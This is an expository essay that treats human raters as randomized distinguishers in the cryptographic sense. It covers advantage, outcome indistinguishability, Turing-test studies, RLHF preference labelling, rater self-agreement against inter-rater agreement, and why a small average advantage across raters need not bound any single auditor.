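# Noisy and inconsistent human raters as randomized distinguishers

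## Distinguishers, advantage and the human rater

In cryptography and complexity theory, two sources of data are indistinguishable when no test from a stated class can tell their samples apart by more than a small margin. Researchers now use the same idea to describe what an AI system achieves. One source is the system, and the other is what it should match, such as its training text, the recorded outcomes of real patients or a human in conversation. The test is often a computation, but it can also be a person or a pool of people paid to judge outputs. People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer the same question differently a week later.

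### Sources, tests and advantage

Call the two sources P and Q. A *distinguisher* D receives a sample x from one of them and answers 1 or 0. Its *signed advantage* is the gap between how often it answers 1 on samples from P and how often it does so on samples from Q:

signed advantage = Pr[D(x) = 1 | x from P] − Pr[D(x) = 1 | x from Q]

The *advantage* is the absolute value of the signed advantage. A test that answers 1 on 70% of samples from P and 62% of samples from Q has a signed advantage of 0.08. Swapping the two rates changes the signed advantage to −0.08 but leaves the advantage at 0.08. An advantage of 0 means the answers carry no information about the source, as with a test that always answers 1 or one that ignores x and tosses a coin.

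Advantage converts easily into the more familiar percentage of correct guesses, provided that half the samples come from each source. Read the answer 1 as a guess of P. The test is then right when it answers 1 to a sample from P or 0 to a sample from Q, so

accuracy = ½ · Pr[1 | P] + ½ · (1 − Pr[1 | Q]) = ½ + ½ · signed advantage

and the signed advantage is twice the accuracy minus one. Somebody who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.10. Somebody who is right 45% of the time has a signed advantage of −0.10 and the same advantage of 0.10, because anyone who reversed their answers would be right 55% of the time. The proviso about equal numbers matters. Where 90 samples in 100 come from P, a test that always answers 1 is right 90% of the time with an advantage of 0.

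A small advantage on one test is weak evidence that P and Q are similar, since a better test might exist. Guarantees therefore cover a class of tests, and P and Q are *ε-indistinguishable* to the class when every test in it has an advantage of at most ε. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves such a guarantee for language models. Each test examines k consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) following a given opening, and the class contains every such test that a recurrent neural network of limited size and running time can compute. If a developer trains a model only to predict the next token and tries two model sizes, then with probability at least 0.9 they obtain a model whose output no test in the class can distinguish from the training text with an advantage above ε. Cao and Vempala subtract in the opposite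 order, model minus training text, and note that the order doesn't matter because swapping a test's 1s and 0s flips the sign.

### Tests that toss coins

A *randomized distinguisher* can give different answers to the same sample. It is usually written D(x; c), where x is the sample and c is the distinguisher's coin tosses, which are independent of the source of x. Each sample has an acceptance probability d(x), the probability over c that the distinguisher answers 1. The signed advantage is the average of d(x) over P minus its average over Q. A distinguisher that answers 1 with probability 0.6 on every sample from P and 0.5 on every sample from Q has an advantage of 0.10, even though its answer to any one sample is uncertain.

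The designer of a computer test chooses whether it uses coins. A human rater's answers vary without anyone choosing that, so c has to stand for whatever makes an answer change from one day to the next.

### Outcome indistinguishability

The clearest modern definition of this kind comes from work on prediction. An algorithm may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but the patient lives through those years only once, so no one can check the number against a frequency for that patient. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing instead whether anyone could tell outcomes generated by the predictor from real ones.

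The procedure begins by picking an individual i at random from the population. The real world supplies the actual outcome, o\*, which is 1 or 0. The predictor supplies a probability, and the toss of a coin with that bias supplies a simulated outcome, õ. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests, up to ε, if for every test A in the class

| Pr[A(i, o\*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε

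Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached, and must not be able to tell whether the outcomes are the historical ones or the program's. The guarantee becomes more demanding as the board gains access to the program:

- The board sees only the files and the outcomes.
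- It also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
- It may query the program about other patients, for instance to see how it treats similar cases.
- It may read the program's code.

The predictor has to make the board answer 1 exactly as often as the real outcomes do, so an excess of 1s counts against it as much as a shortage. The board's answers have no built-in meaning, and a distinguisher's 1 is not a pass mark, as Dwork and colleagues stress. In the older literature on forecasting, by contrast, a good forecaster tries to pass a test, and a higher chance of passing is better.

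The definition sets a worst-case standard because its bound must hold for every test in the class. If ε is 0.1, a single test with an advantage of 0.2 violates the definition, even if a million others have an advantage of 0. The bound doesn't apply to tests outside the class. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, and that no efficient test can tell which are which. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance then satisfies the definition for the class of efficient tests, even though its prediction for every patient is off by 50 percentage points. If the class instead contains a test for every possible subset of the population, efficient or not, only predictors close to the true probabilities satisfy the definition.

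Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a more extreme case, in which every test in the class ignores half of the population. A predictor can then be arbitrary on that half and still satisfy the definition perfectly. So when a particular doctor or auditor is offered a guarantee of this form, it matters a great deal whether their way of judging is in the class.

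The number of samples the person sees also matters. Dwork and colleagues start with a test that separates real batches of m files from simulated ones with advantage ε, and use it to build a randomized test for a single file. The new test places the file at a random position in a batch, fills the earlier positions with real cases and the later ones with simulated cases, and runs the batch test. Averaged over the random position, its advantage is at least ε/m. A bound of ε/m on single files therefore implies a bound of ε on batches of m, as long as the class of tests is rich enough to include the constructed test. If a person reads 50 outputs, a single-output bound of 0.01 gives, by this argument, a bound no better than 0.50 for the batch.

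### A person in the role of the test

Under these definitions, D can be a person. In the three-party version of the Turing test, D is an interrogator who chats with a human and a machine at the same time and then picks the one who seems human. P is the set of games with the human on the left, Q is the set with the human on the right, and an output of 1 means "left". If the two arrangements are equally common, the signed advantage is again 2 × accuracy − 1.

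In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 284 students and online workers. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators identified the human in only 27% of games, a signed advantage of −0.46. In a later round of 15-minute games, they identified the human in 41% of games against GPT-5 (−0.18) and 83% against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s (0.66).

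Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing when interrogators do no better than chance, so GPT-4.5 passed. Measured by advantage, however, it is far from indistinguishable from a person. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.46. Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves and reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that some real people would presumably win most of their games against other people. That is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass, but it doesn't reduce the advantage.

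An average near zero can also hide large differences between kinds of judgement. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, played a similar game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 participants. Their score is the number of correct judgements minus incorrect ones, divided by all judgements, including the undecided. This equals the signed advantage that would result if every undecided judge tossed a fair coin. Over 178 judgements (66 correct, 70 incorrect, 42 undecided), the score was −0.02. But judgements based on language scored −0.35, often because the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Those that drew on the known habits and limits of language models scored 0.29, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

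The participants' own scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.53. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each participant made only about five judgements and chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.4.

Most of the human judgements that shape AI systems are preference labels rather than guesses about who wrote something. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt because choosing the better answer is much easier than writing an ideal one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to get high scores from it. Labellers commonly mark their choice on a graded scale that runs from one response to the other, according to a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).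 If one response comes from P and the other from Q, in random order, a labeller who has to choose is a distinguisher whose signed advantage is twice P's win rate, minus one, though whether a preference amounts to noticing a difference is a separate question.

The labels are noisy because people make them under time pressure, with instructions that leave room for interpretation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of labelling, accounts for this noise. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Liu and colleagues note that the model assumes that all labellers share one preference mechanism, whereas real labellers differ in expertise,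 attention, values and consistency.

### Two readings of a noisy evaluator

Suppose the chance of a vote for response A over response B is 70%. We can't tell from this figure alone where the randomness comes from.

The randomness may come from within one rater. If she sees the same comparison on a hundred separate occasions, without remembering it, she picks A about seventy times. The coins c are then her attention, her mood, or whatever she read just before. The same 70% can also arise in a pool of people who never waver, if seven in ten always pick A, three in ten always pick B, and each comparison goes to a new person. In that case c is the identity of the person chosen. The *averaged evaluator* is the test that gives each item to a randomly chosen member of a pool. Most real labelling has both sources of randomness, since the raters differ from one another and also waver individually.

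For this comparison, the wavering person and the pool of steady people have the same acceptance probability, 0.7. If they match on every item, they have the same advantage for every choice of P and Q, because advantage depends on the test only through d(x). Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for outcome indistinguishability. They allow randomized tests and reduce each to a function of the individual, namely the probability that the test answers 1 when the outcome is 1 minus the probability that it answers 1 when the outcome is 0. Two tests with the same function have the same advantage, even if they work differently. A bound on acceptance probabilities therefore holds for the wavering person exactly when it holds for the pool. It cannot show which of them produced the answers, even though large advantages of opposite sign may cancel out within the pool.

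In the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen, each participant served as interrogator four times, against four different kinds of opponent, and so met the slang-using GPT-4.5 at most once. Interrogators found the human in 27% of the games against it. That would happen if every interrogator had about a one-in-four chance of finding the human, or if about a quarter of them always found the human and the rest never did. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but one verdict per person is not enough to tell where. No trait that Jones and Bergen measured, including age and knowledge of language models, predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups, and they leave open for future work whether some people can reliably tell. Finding out would require many answers from each person, with a record of who gave them.

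A company that wants to know how a crowd will receive its product can work with the average over raters. But an auditor is one person, who brings the same habits and blind spots to every output she reads. We therefore also need to ask what a particular person can still notice when the noisy or averaged evaluator has an advantage of at most ε.

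## Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one rater

When raters split on an item, asking the same people again can show whether they hold steady but different views or are unsure and waver. The test compares *self-agreement*, which is how often one rater gives the same answer to an item on two occasions, with *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often two different raters give the same answer to an item. If raters are all alike and only waver, self-agreement should be no higher than inter-rater agreement. If they have stable differences, it should be higher.

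### The agreement identity

Let p_r(x) be the probability that rater r answers 1 on item x. It is 1 for a rater who always answers 1 and 0.5 for one who is completely torn. Her answers on two occasions match if both are 1 or both are 0, so if the occasions are independent,

Pr[r agrees with herself on x] = p_r(x)² + (1 − p_r(x))² = 1 − 2p_r(x) + 2p_r(x)²

For two raters r and s who answer independently, the corresponding probability is

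Pr[r and s agree on x] = p_r(x)p_s(x) + (1 − p_r(x))(1 − p_s(x)) = 1 − p_r(x) − p_s(x) + 2p_r(x)p_s(x)

Now average over raters drawn at random from the pool. Write m(x) for the mean of p_r(x), which is also the probability that the averaged evaluator answers 1. Average self-agreement on x is 1 − 2m(x) plus twice the mean of p_r(x)². Average inter-rater agreement is 1 − 2m(x) plus twice the square of m(x). Subtracting leaves twice the gap between the mean of the squares and the square of the mean, and that gap is the variance. Averaging over items gives

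self-agreement − inter-rater agreement = 2 × (variance of p_r(x) across raters, averaged over items)

In a pool of n raters, this holds exactly for pairs of different people if the variance uses the divisor n − 1 instead of n. For scales with more than two answers, the gap is the sum, over the possible answers, of the variance across raters in the probability of giving that answer. The factor of 2 arises because the two variances on a two-answer scale are equal.

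A variance can't be negative, so self-agreement can't fall below inter-rater agreement while the assumptions hold. The two are equal only if all raters have the same probability of answering 1 on each item, and in that case every rater has the same advantage as the averaged evaluator. A positive variance doesn't imply that raters differ in their ability to tell the two sources apart, because they may differ only in strictness. Suppose one rater answers 1 ten percentage points more often than another on every item. This adds to the variance, but the two raters have the same signed advantage, because the extra ten points cancel when we subtract the rate on Q from the rate on P.

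### What one agreement figure leaves open

Take an inter-rater agreement of 63% as an illustration, and suppose for simplicity that all items are alike. Then m² + (1 − m)² = 0.63, which gives m ≈ 0.755 (or 0.245, if we swap the labels). Very different pools fit this figure:

| Pool | Inter-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Variance of p_r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical raters, who each answer 1 with probability 0.755 | 63% | 63% | 0 |
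| Raters who differ somewhat and waver somewhat | 63% | 80% | 0.085 |
| Steady raters: 75.5% always answer 1, 24.5% always answer 0 | 63% | 100% | 0.185 |

Inter-rater agreement is the same in all three pools, so measuring it can't distinguish them. In the pool of identical raters, a colleague's answer predicts a rater's next answer exactly as well as the rater's own earlier answer does.

Real items also vary in difficulty. Agreement would again be 63% if the raters were unanimous on 26% of items and split evenly on the other 74%. The same ambiguity remains on the split items, where every rater might be choosing at random or two equal groups might consistently disagree.

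Self-agreement can separate inconsistency within a rater from disagreement between raters only if each rater's repeated answers are independent, and memory can make them dependent. If a rater's two answers have covariance c, her self-agreement rises by 2c, and using the identity wrongly attributes that rise to differences between raters. For example, a rater who picks response A with probability 0.7 would match her first answer 58% of the time if the repeats were independent. If she remembers her first answer and always repeats it, c is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and her self-agreement is 100%. A pool of such raters, all equally unsure, would look like a pool in which some raters consistently prefer A and the rest consistently prefer the other response.

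A long gap between the two ratings weakens raters' memory of their first answer but gives them time to change their minds. Someone who firmly prefers A in March and B in April disagrees with herself even though she was never unsure. No choice of gap removes both problems, so the length of the gap in each experiment matters.

### Experiments that repeat the question

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether raters give the same preference labels a second time. The study is about whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries and personal details from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each query, a language model wrote two responses, one with access to nine entries from the participant's profile and one without. Participants compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the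 same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where the original preference was strong (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where it was slight (58.6%). All 75 original answers stated a preference, so answering "about the same" the second time counts as a change. The 24 changes may therefore include some lost preferences as well as reversals.

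The sample is small. If we treat the 75 answers as independent, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, but the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave the answers. One would expect a difference between strong and slight preferences, but the observed difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. An automatic screen had also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, and raters would probably have chosen less consistently between more similar responses.

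Preferences across the whole study were close to evenly split. When the model had ordinary instructions about using memory, participants preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the response without it in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. The repeated comparisons suggest that people still had real preferences, because somebody who answered at random, with the study's usual share of ties, would pick the same side on the repeat only about 40% of the time. Some of the evenness comes from averaging over different language models. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, participants preferred the response without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%, whereas with Claude-Opus-5 they preferred the response with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%.

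However, this study can't provide the other half of the identity, inter-rater agreement. Participants judged responses to their own queries, which contained their own details, so no two people judged the same item.

An experiment on a different kind of judgement measured both disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one rater, and its raters were much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from a university community to rate how similar two chatbot responses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of the 90 pairs got ratings from three people. They rated overall similarity in one round, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. In each round, every rater saw three of the pairs twice, with at least 12 other items in between and the two responses in reverse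 order the second time, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating.

| Judgement | Same rater, exactly the same score | Same rater, within one point | Different raters, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

No rater changed a score by more than one point, while different raters were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. This suggests stable differences between people. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because when Qiu and colleagues slipped in pairs of identical responses, raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements and one point less in the other two.

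Finding no large changes in 24 out of 24 repeats is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Even if the repeats were independent, the true rate of large changes could be as high as 12%. Raters may also have recognised some of the pairs, because the repeats fell within a single session. Reversing the order of the texts would do little to prevent raters from repeating a score, since two texts are equally similar in either order. Similarity ratings may well also be easier to reproduce than a choice of which response is better.

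*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household and service robots, uses repeats for another purpose, to weight participants by their consistency. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose one or more of five reasonable actions for a robot to take. The researchers had picked these ten from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed the most. Everyone saw the same twenty scenes twice, with no sign that they were repeats. Zhang and colleagues treat differences between participants as genuine preferences and changes within a participant as noise. They score each person by the share of selection decisions that stayed the same, then use these scores as weights when they average a model's results across people.

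The weighting would still give a participant who answered at random about half the weight of a perfectly consistent one. Participants chose 2.24 of the five actions on average, or 45%. Someone who chose at random at that rate both times would repeat about half of the individual decisions, because 0.45² + 0.55² is about 0.5.

### Near-duplicates in existing datasets

Planned repeats are rare in large preference datasets. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in two datasets that record who gave each rating. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Both use scales of roughly 0 to 100.

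To find near-duplicates, the researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms threshold is lower because nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences.

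By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Neither figure is a rate of self-disagreement. The matching in PRISM compared only the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half the cases the person was scoring two different answers to the same question and may have had good reason to score them differently. The share of inconsistent pairs also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. In a robustness check with the same threshold of 0.9, Ghafouri and colleagues count 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%.

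The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the seven deserve different scores. In one of these pairs, one prompt is a question about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details the school holds on its pupils. In 106 observations of these four pairs, people scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The appendix classifies those answers as consistent, but the 240 also includes them.

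The other three pairs each contain the same request in different words, so they are a better test of a rater's consistency. Over 281 observations, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Changes of this kind can have two sources. For the reactor prompts, the average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording seems to have alarmed people more in general. For a pair about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people changed their scores by more than 30 points. The changes for that pair went in both directions and cancelled out, so someone looking only at the averages would conclude that the wording made no difference.

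In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the 44 cases come from the list of inconsistent pairs, which excludes exact repeats with close scores, so we can't tell from them how often such large differences occur.

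The researchers sorted the 44 by what they think went wrong. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no opinion and gave a score because the task required one. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same survey question almost at random when asked again months later. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever is on their mind. For example, one annotator gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

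These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they present this pattern as evidence for the scheme. But they had used the type of content to help choose the labels, so the pattern partly results from how they labeled the cases.

PluriHarms claims that inconsistency biases harm ratings towards leniency. Less consistent annotators gave lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The more consistent half of annotators scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. If that is right, averaging over many annotators won't remove the effect of inconsistency, because the errors all go in the same direction.

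The measure behind this correlation, however, uses different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than repeated items. It is the variance of a person's scores within a theme, divided by the variance that the person's scores would have in a random group of prompts of the same size. A high ratio could mean that the person answers erratically, or that she sees large differences between mild and severe prompts on the same theme, which is a sign of careful judgement. The correlation therefore shows that people whose scores vary more within themes are more lenient, but not whether people who answer erratically are.

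The same doubt applies to the results of filtering annotators by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. It also lacks a comparison with a randomly chosen half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change simply because the pool is smaller. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

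Age, education, politics and psychological traits did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent. In the study's model for PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. One overall consistency score per person may therefore miss a lot, since the same person can be much more consistent on some themes than on others.

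As a remedy, they propose planning repeats from the start. About 5% to 8% of each annotator's items would be repeats, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would expose anyone who answers at random, but it would give only a rough estimate of self-agreement for everyone else. With 20 repeats and a true self-agreement of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Converting self-agreement into a flip rate, the chance that a rater departs from their usual answer, requires further assumptions.

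### Models that separate stable differences from error

If a rater has labelled an item only once and disagrees with everyone else, she may hold a firm minority opinion or she may have made a mistake. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with statistical models that pool her answers over many items or pool the answers of people like her. Each model depends on an assumption about what a stable difference between raters looks like.

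Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that psychologists use for test scores. It gives each label a hidden score for how likely the label is to be correct:

score = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label of item j, β_j is its difficulty, and ρ_i represents annotator i's stable tendencies, such as carelessness or lack of expertise. σ_ijt is the noise on occasion t, from causes such as tiredness or distraction. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is annotator i's stable interpretation of item j. If the annotator sees the item again, σ_ijt changes but δ_ij does not. The two can't be separated with only one answer per person per item, so repeated ratings are needed here, as they are for the agreement identity.

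They test the model on 500 items in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four people labelled the items and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. This gives two definitions of an error, which lead to very different results.

When an error means departing from the consensus label, most of the variation is between items. The estimated variance, on the model's log-odds scale, is 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for the round of labelling. When an error means that annotators later reject their own label and explanation, the variance is 1.41 for annotators and almost zero for items. People tended to depart from the consensus on the same hard items, but some rejected their own earlier work far more often than others did.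 The 1.41 is a rough estimate because it comes from four people. Still, it is a good reason not to use disagreement with the majority to measure disagreement with oneself.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead pools the answers of similar people. Earlier models of this type assume that each item has one correct label, so they treat a minority with its own consistent view as incompetent. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per item for each group of annotators, such as a demographic group. On any item, an annotator either gives their group's label or produces spam, meaning an answer that ignores the item. An annotator's competence is the probability of not producing spam. The fitting procedure searches for the group labels and competences that make the recorded answers most probable. The model tends to treat an unusual answer as the group's view if several members give it, and as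 spam if only one does.

To test this, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators in two groups, a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, with 500 items and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four older models got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles. Raising the average rate of spam from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4%.

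The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes, with everyone in a group sharing one view, but real people don't always think like their group. In the example with 63% agreement, suppose the quarter of steady raters who always answer 0 are spread evenly across the recorded groups. NUTMEG would then have to treat their answers as spam and give them low competence, even though they are consistent. A model like this can protect a minority that the dataset has labelled in advance, but it still treats an individual with firm, unusual views as careless.

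Even perfectly separating disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater wouldn't explain why raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators judging whether a response is helpful. One always takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answer on every repeat, and they will often disagree with each other. The variance across raters is then real and stable, but it comes from an unclear question, and better instructions might remove much of it.

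### Why figures from different datasets do not subtract

Half the gap between self-agreement and inter-rater agreement equals the variance only when both rates describe the same people and the same items. Combining 68% self-agreement from the study of chatbot memory with 63% inter-rater agreement from another study would give 0.025, but this meaningless number would not be evidence that raters hardly differ.

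When self-agreement and inter-rater agreement come from different datasets, a difference in difficulty alone can produce almost any estimate of the variance between raters. If identical raters label two datasets, the true variance is zero in both. Suppose every rater answers 1 with probability 0.95 on each item of the easy dataset and 0.6 on each item of the hard one. Both kinds of agreement are then 90.5% on the easy dataset and 52% on the hard one. Subtracting the hard dataset's inter-rater agreement from the easy dataset's self-agreement gives 38.5 percentage points and a variance of 0.19, which suggests sharply opposed groups of raters. Subtracting the easy dataset's inter-rater agreement from the hard dataset's self-agreement gives a negative variance, which is impossible.

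Consistency rates are comparable only if the scale and the scoring rule also match. Qiu and colleagues' raters reproduced their exact scores 67% to 79% of the time, and participants in the memory study chose the same side 68% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than staying on the same side of it. The time between ratings also differed, with minutes for the first group and three days for the second.

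Even two rates from the same dataset may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues measure one person's consistency as the share of decisions that stayed the same, so an action the person left out both times counts as a match. Their score for comparing two people ignores actions that neither person chose. If all participants chose at random at the average rate, the first measure would be about 50% and the second about 45%. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that there are stable differences between the participants.

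## Why a bound on the average rater need not bound any single rater

Suppose a developer finds that the averaged evaluator can hardly tell a system's outputs (P) from a reference source (Q). We may be able to infer almost nothing from this result about whether a particular auditor reading those outputs can tell the difference.

### Three guarantees

Write a_r for rater r's signed advantage. The averaged evaluator picks r at random, without regard to the source, so its chance of answering 1 on any sample is the mean of the raters' chances. Its signed advantage is therefore the mean of a_r. Someone who claims that "raters can't tell P from Q to within ε" might mean any of three things:

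| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pool guarantee | The mean of the raters' signed advantages lies between −ε and ε |
| Typical-rater guarantee | The mean of the raters' advantages (their absolute values) is at most ε |
| Every-rater guarantee | No rater's advantage is above ε |

The every-rater guarantee implies the typical-rater guarantee, because a mean can't exceed the largest number in it. The typical-rater guarantee implies the pool guarantee because, for n raters,

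|a_1 + … + a_n| / n ≤ (|a_1| + … + |a_n|) / n

Positive and negative terms can cancel on the left, but not on the right.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose that half the raters answer 1 on every sample from P and 0 on every sample from Q, and the other half do the reverse. Half the signed advantages are 1 and half are −1, so their mean is 0. The pool guarantee holds with ε = 0 even though every rater separates the sources perfectly. Collecting more answers from the averaged evaluator wouldn't help distinguish the sources, because each answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the sample.

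If 20 of 1,000 raters have a signed advantage of 0.9 and the other 980 have 0, the mean advantage is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, with no positive and negative advantages canceling. The typical-rater guarantee holds with ε = 0.02, but each of those 20 raters can identify the source 95% of the time.

### How many strong raters a small average allows

A small average does limit the number of strong raters if no a_r is negative. Let s be the share of raters with an advantage of δ or more. They contribute at least s × δ to the mean and nobody else subtracts anything, so s × δ ≤ ε and

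s ≤ ε/δ

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.5, at most 4% of raters can have an advantage of 0.5 or more. The mean alone can't give a tighter limit, because a pool with 4% of raters at 0.5 and the rest at 0 has a mean of 0.02. The same limit holds under the typical-rater guarantee without any assumption about signs, because that guarantee averages absolute values, which are never negative.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption about signs. If signed advantages can go as low as −β, adding β to each and repeating the argument gives a limit of (ε + β)/(δ + β). Allowing raters to be only slightly reversed, with β = 0.1, raises the limit in the example from 4% to 20%. A pool with 20% of raters at an advantage of 0.5 and 80% at −0.1 has a mean of 0.02 and reaches this limit.

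Even the 4% limit applies to the share of strong raters in the pool, so it puts little constraint on any particular rater. In a pool of n raters with no negative a_r, one rater's advantage can be as high as nε. For ε = 0.02, that is 0.2 in a pool of ten, and in a pool of 50 or more it is no limit. A checker drawn at random from the pool would have at most a 4% chance of being one of the strong raters, but organisations usually choose auditors because they notice things, not at random.

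### The averaging argument

Cryptographers have a standard argument for replacing a randomized test with a fixed one, and it can seem to close this gap. *Note on the averaging and hybrid arguments and prediction vs. distinguishing* (2006), a set of Princeton course notes, states it for a computation that takes an input x and a random string y. If the computation is correct with probability at least ρ over both x and y, then some fixed string y₀ makes it correct with probability at least ρ over x alone. This holds because the overall success rate is the mean of the success rates for each y, and at least one of these rates must be as large as the mean.

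The same reasoning works for signed advantage. If D(x; c) has a signed advantage of 0.1 on average over its coins c, some fixed setting of the coins gives an advantage of at least 0.1. If the average is negative, swapping the test's 1s and 0s makes it positive. Many proofs can therefore ignore randomness. When a class contains every fixed setting of a randomized test, and each has an advantage of at most ε, the randomized test's advantage is also at most ε.

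Now let c be the identity of the rater. By the same argument, some rater does at least as well as the averaged evaluator. This is a lower bound on the best rater, but anyone worried about a perceptive auditor needs an upper bound. In the pool of 1,000, the lower bound on the best rater's advantage is only 0.018, even though 20 raters have an advantage of 0.9.

A weak average does not imply that every setting is weak. Suppose a test tosses a fair coin, runs a perfect distinguisher on heads and gives the opposite of its answer on tails. The randomized test has an advantage of 0, although each of its two fixed settings has an advantage of 1. A guarantee therefore covers individual raters only if its class of tests contains each rater's way of judging as a separate test, not just the averaged evaluator.

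### Whether anyone is reliably wrong

One might object that raters' advantages have opposite signs only in matters of taste, where some people like long answers and others like short ones, so their preferences can cancel. Detection, however, has a right answer. Raters who see no difference will guess and have an advantage of 0, and raters who see one will be right more often than not. If nobody is reliably wrong, no a_r is negative and the ε/δ limit applies.

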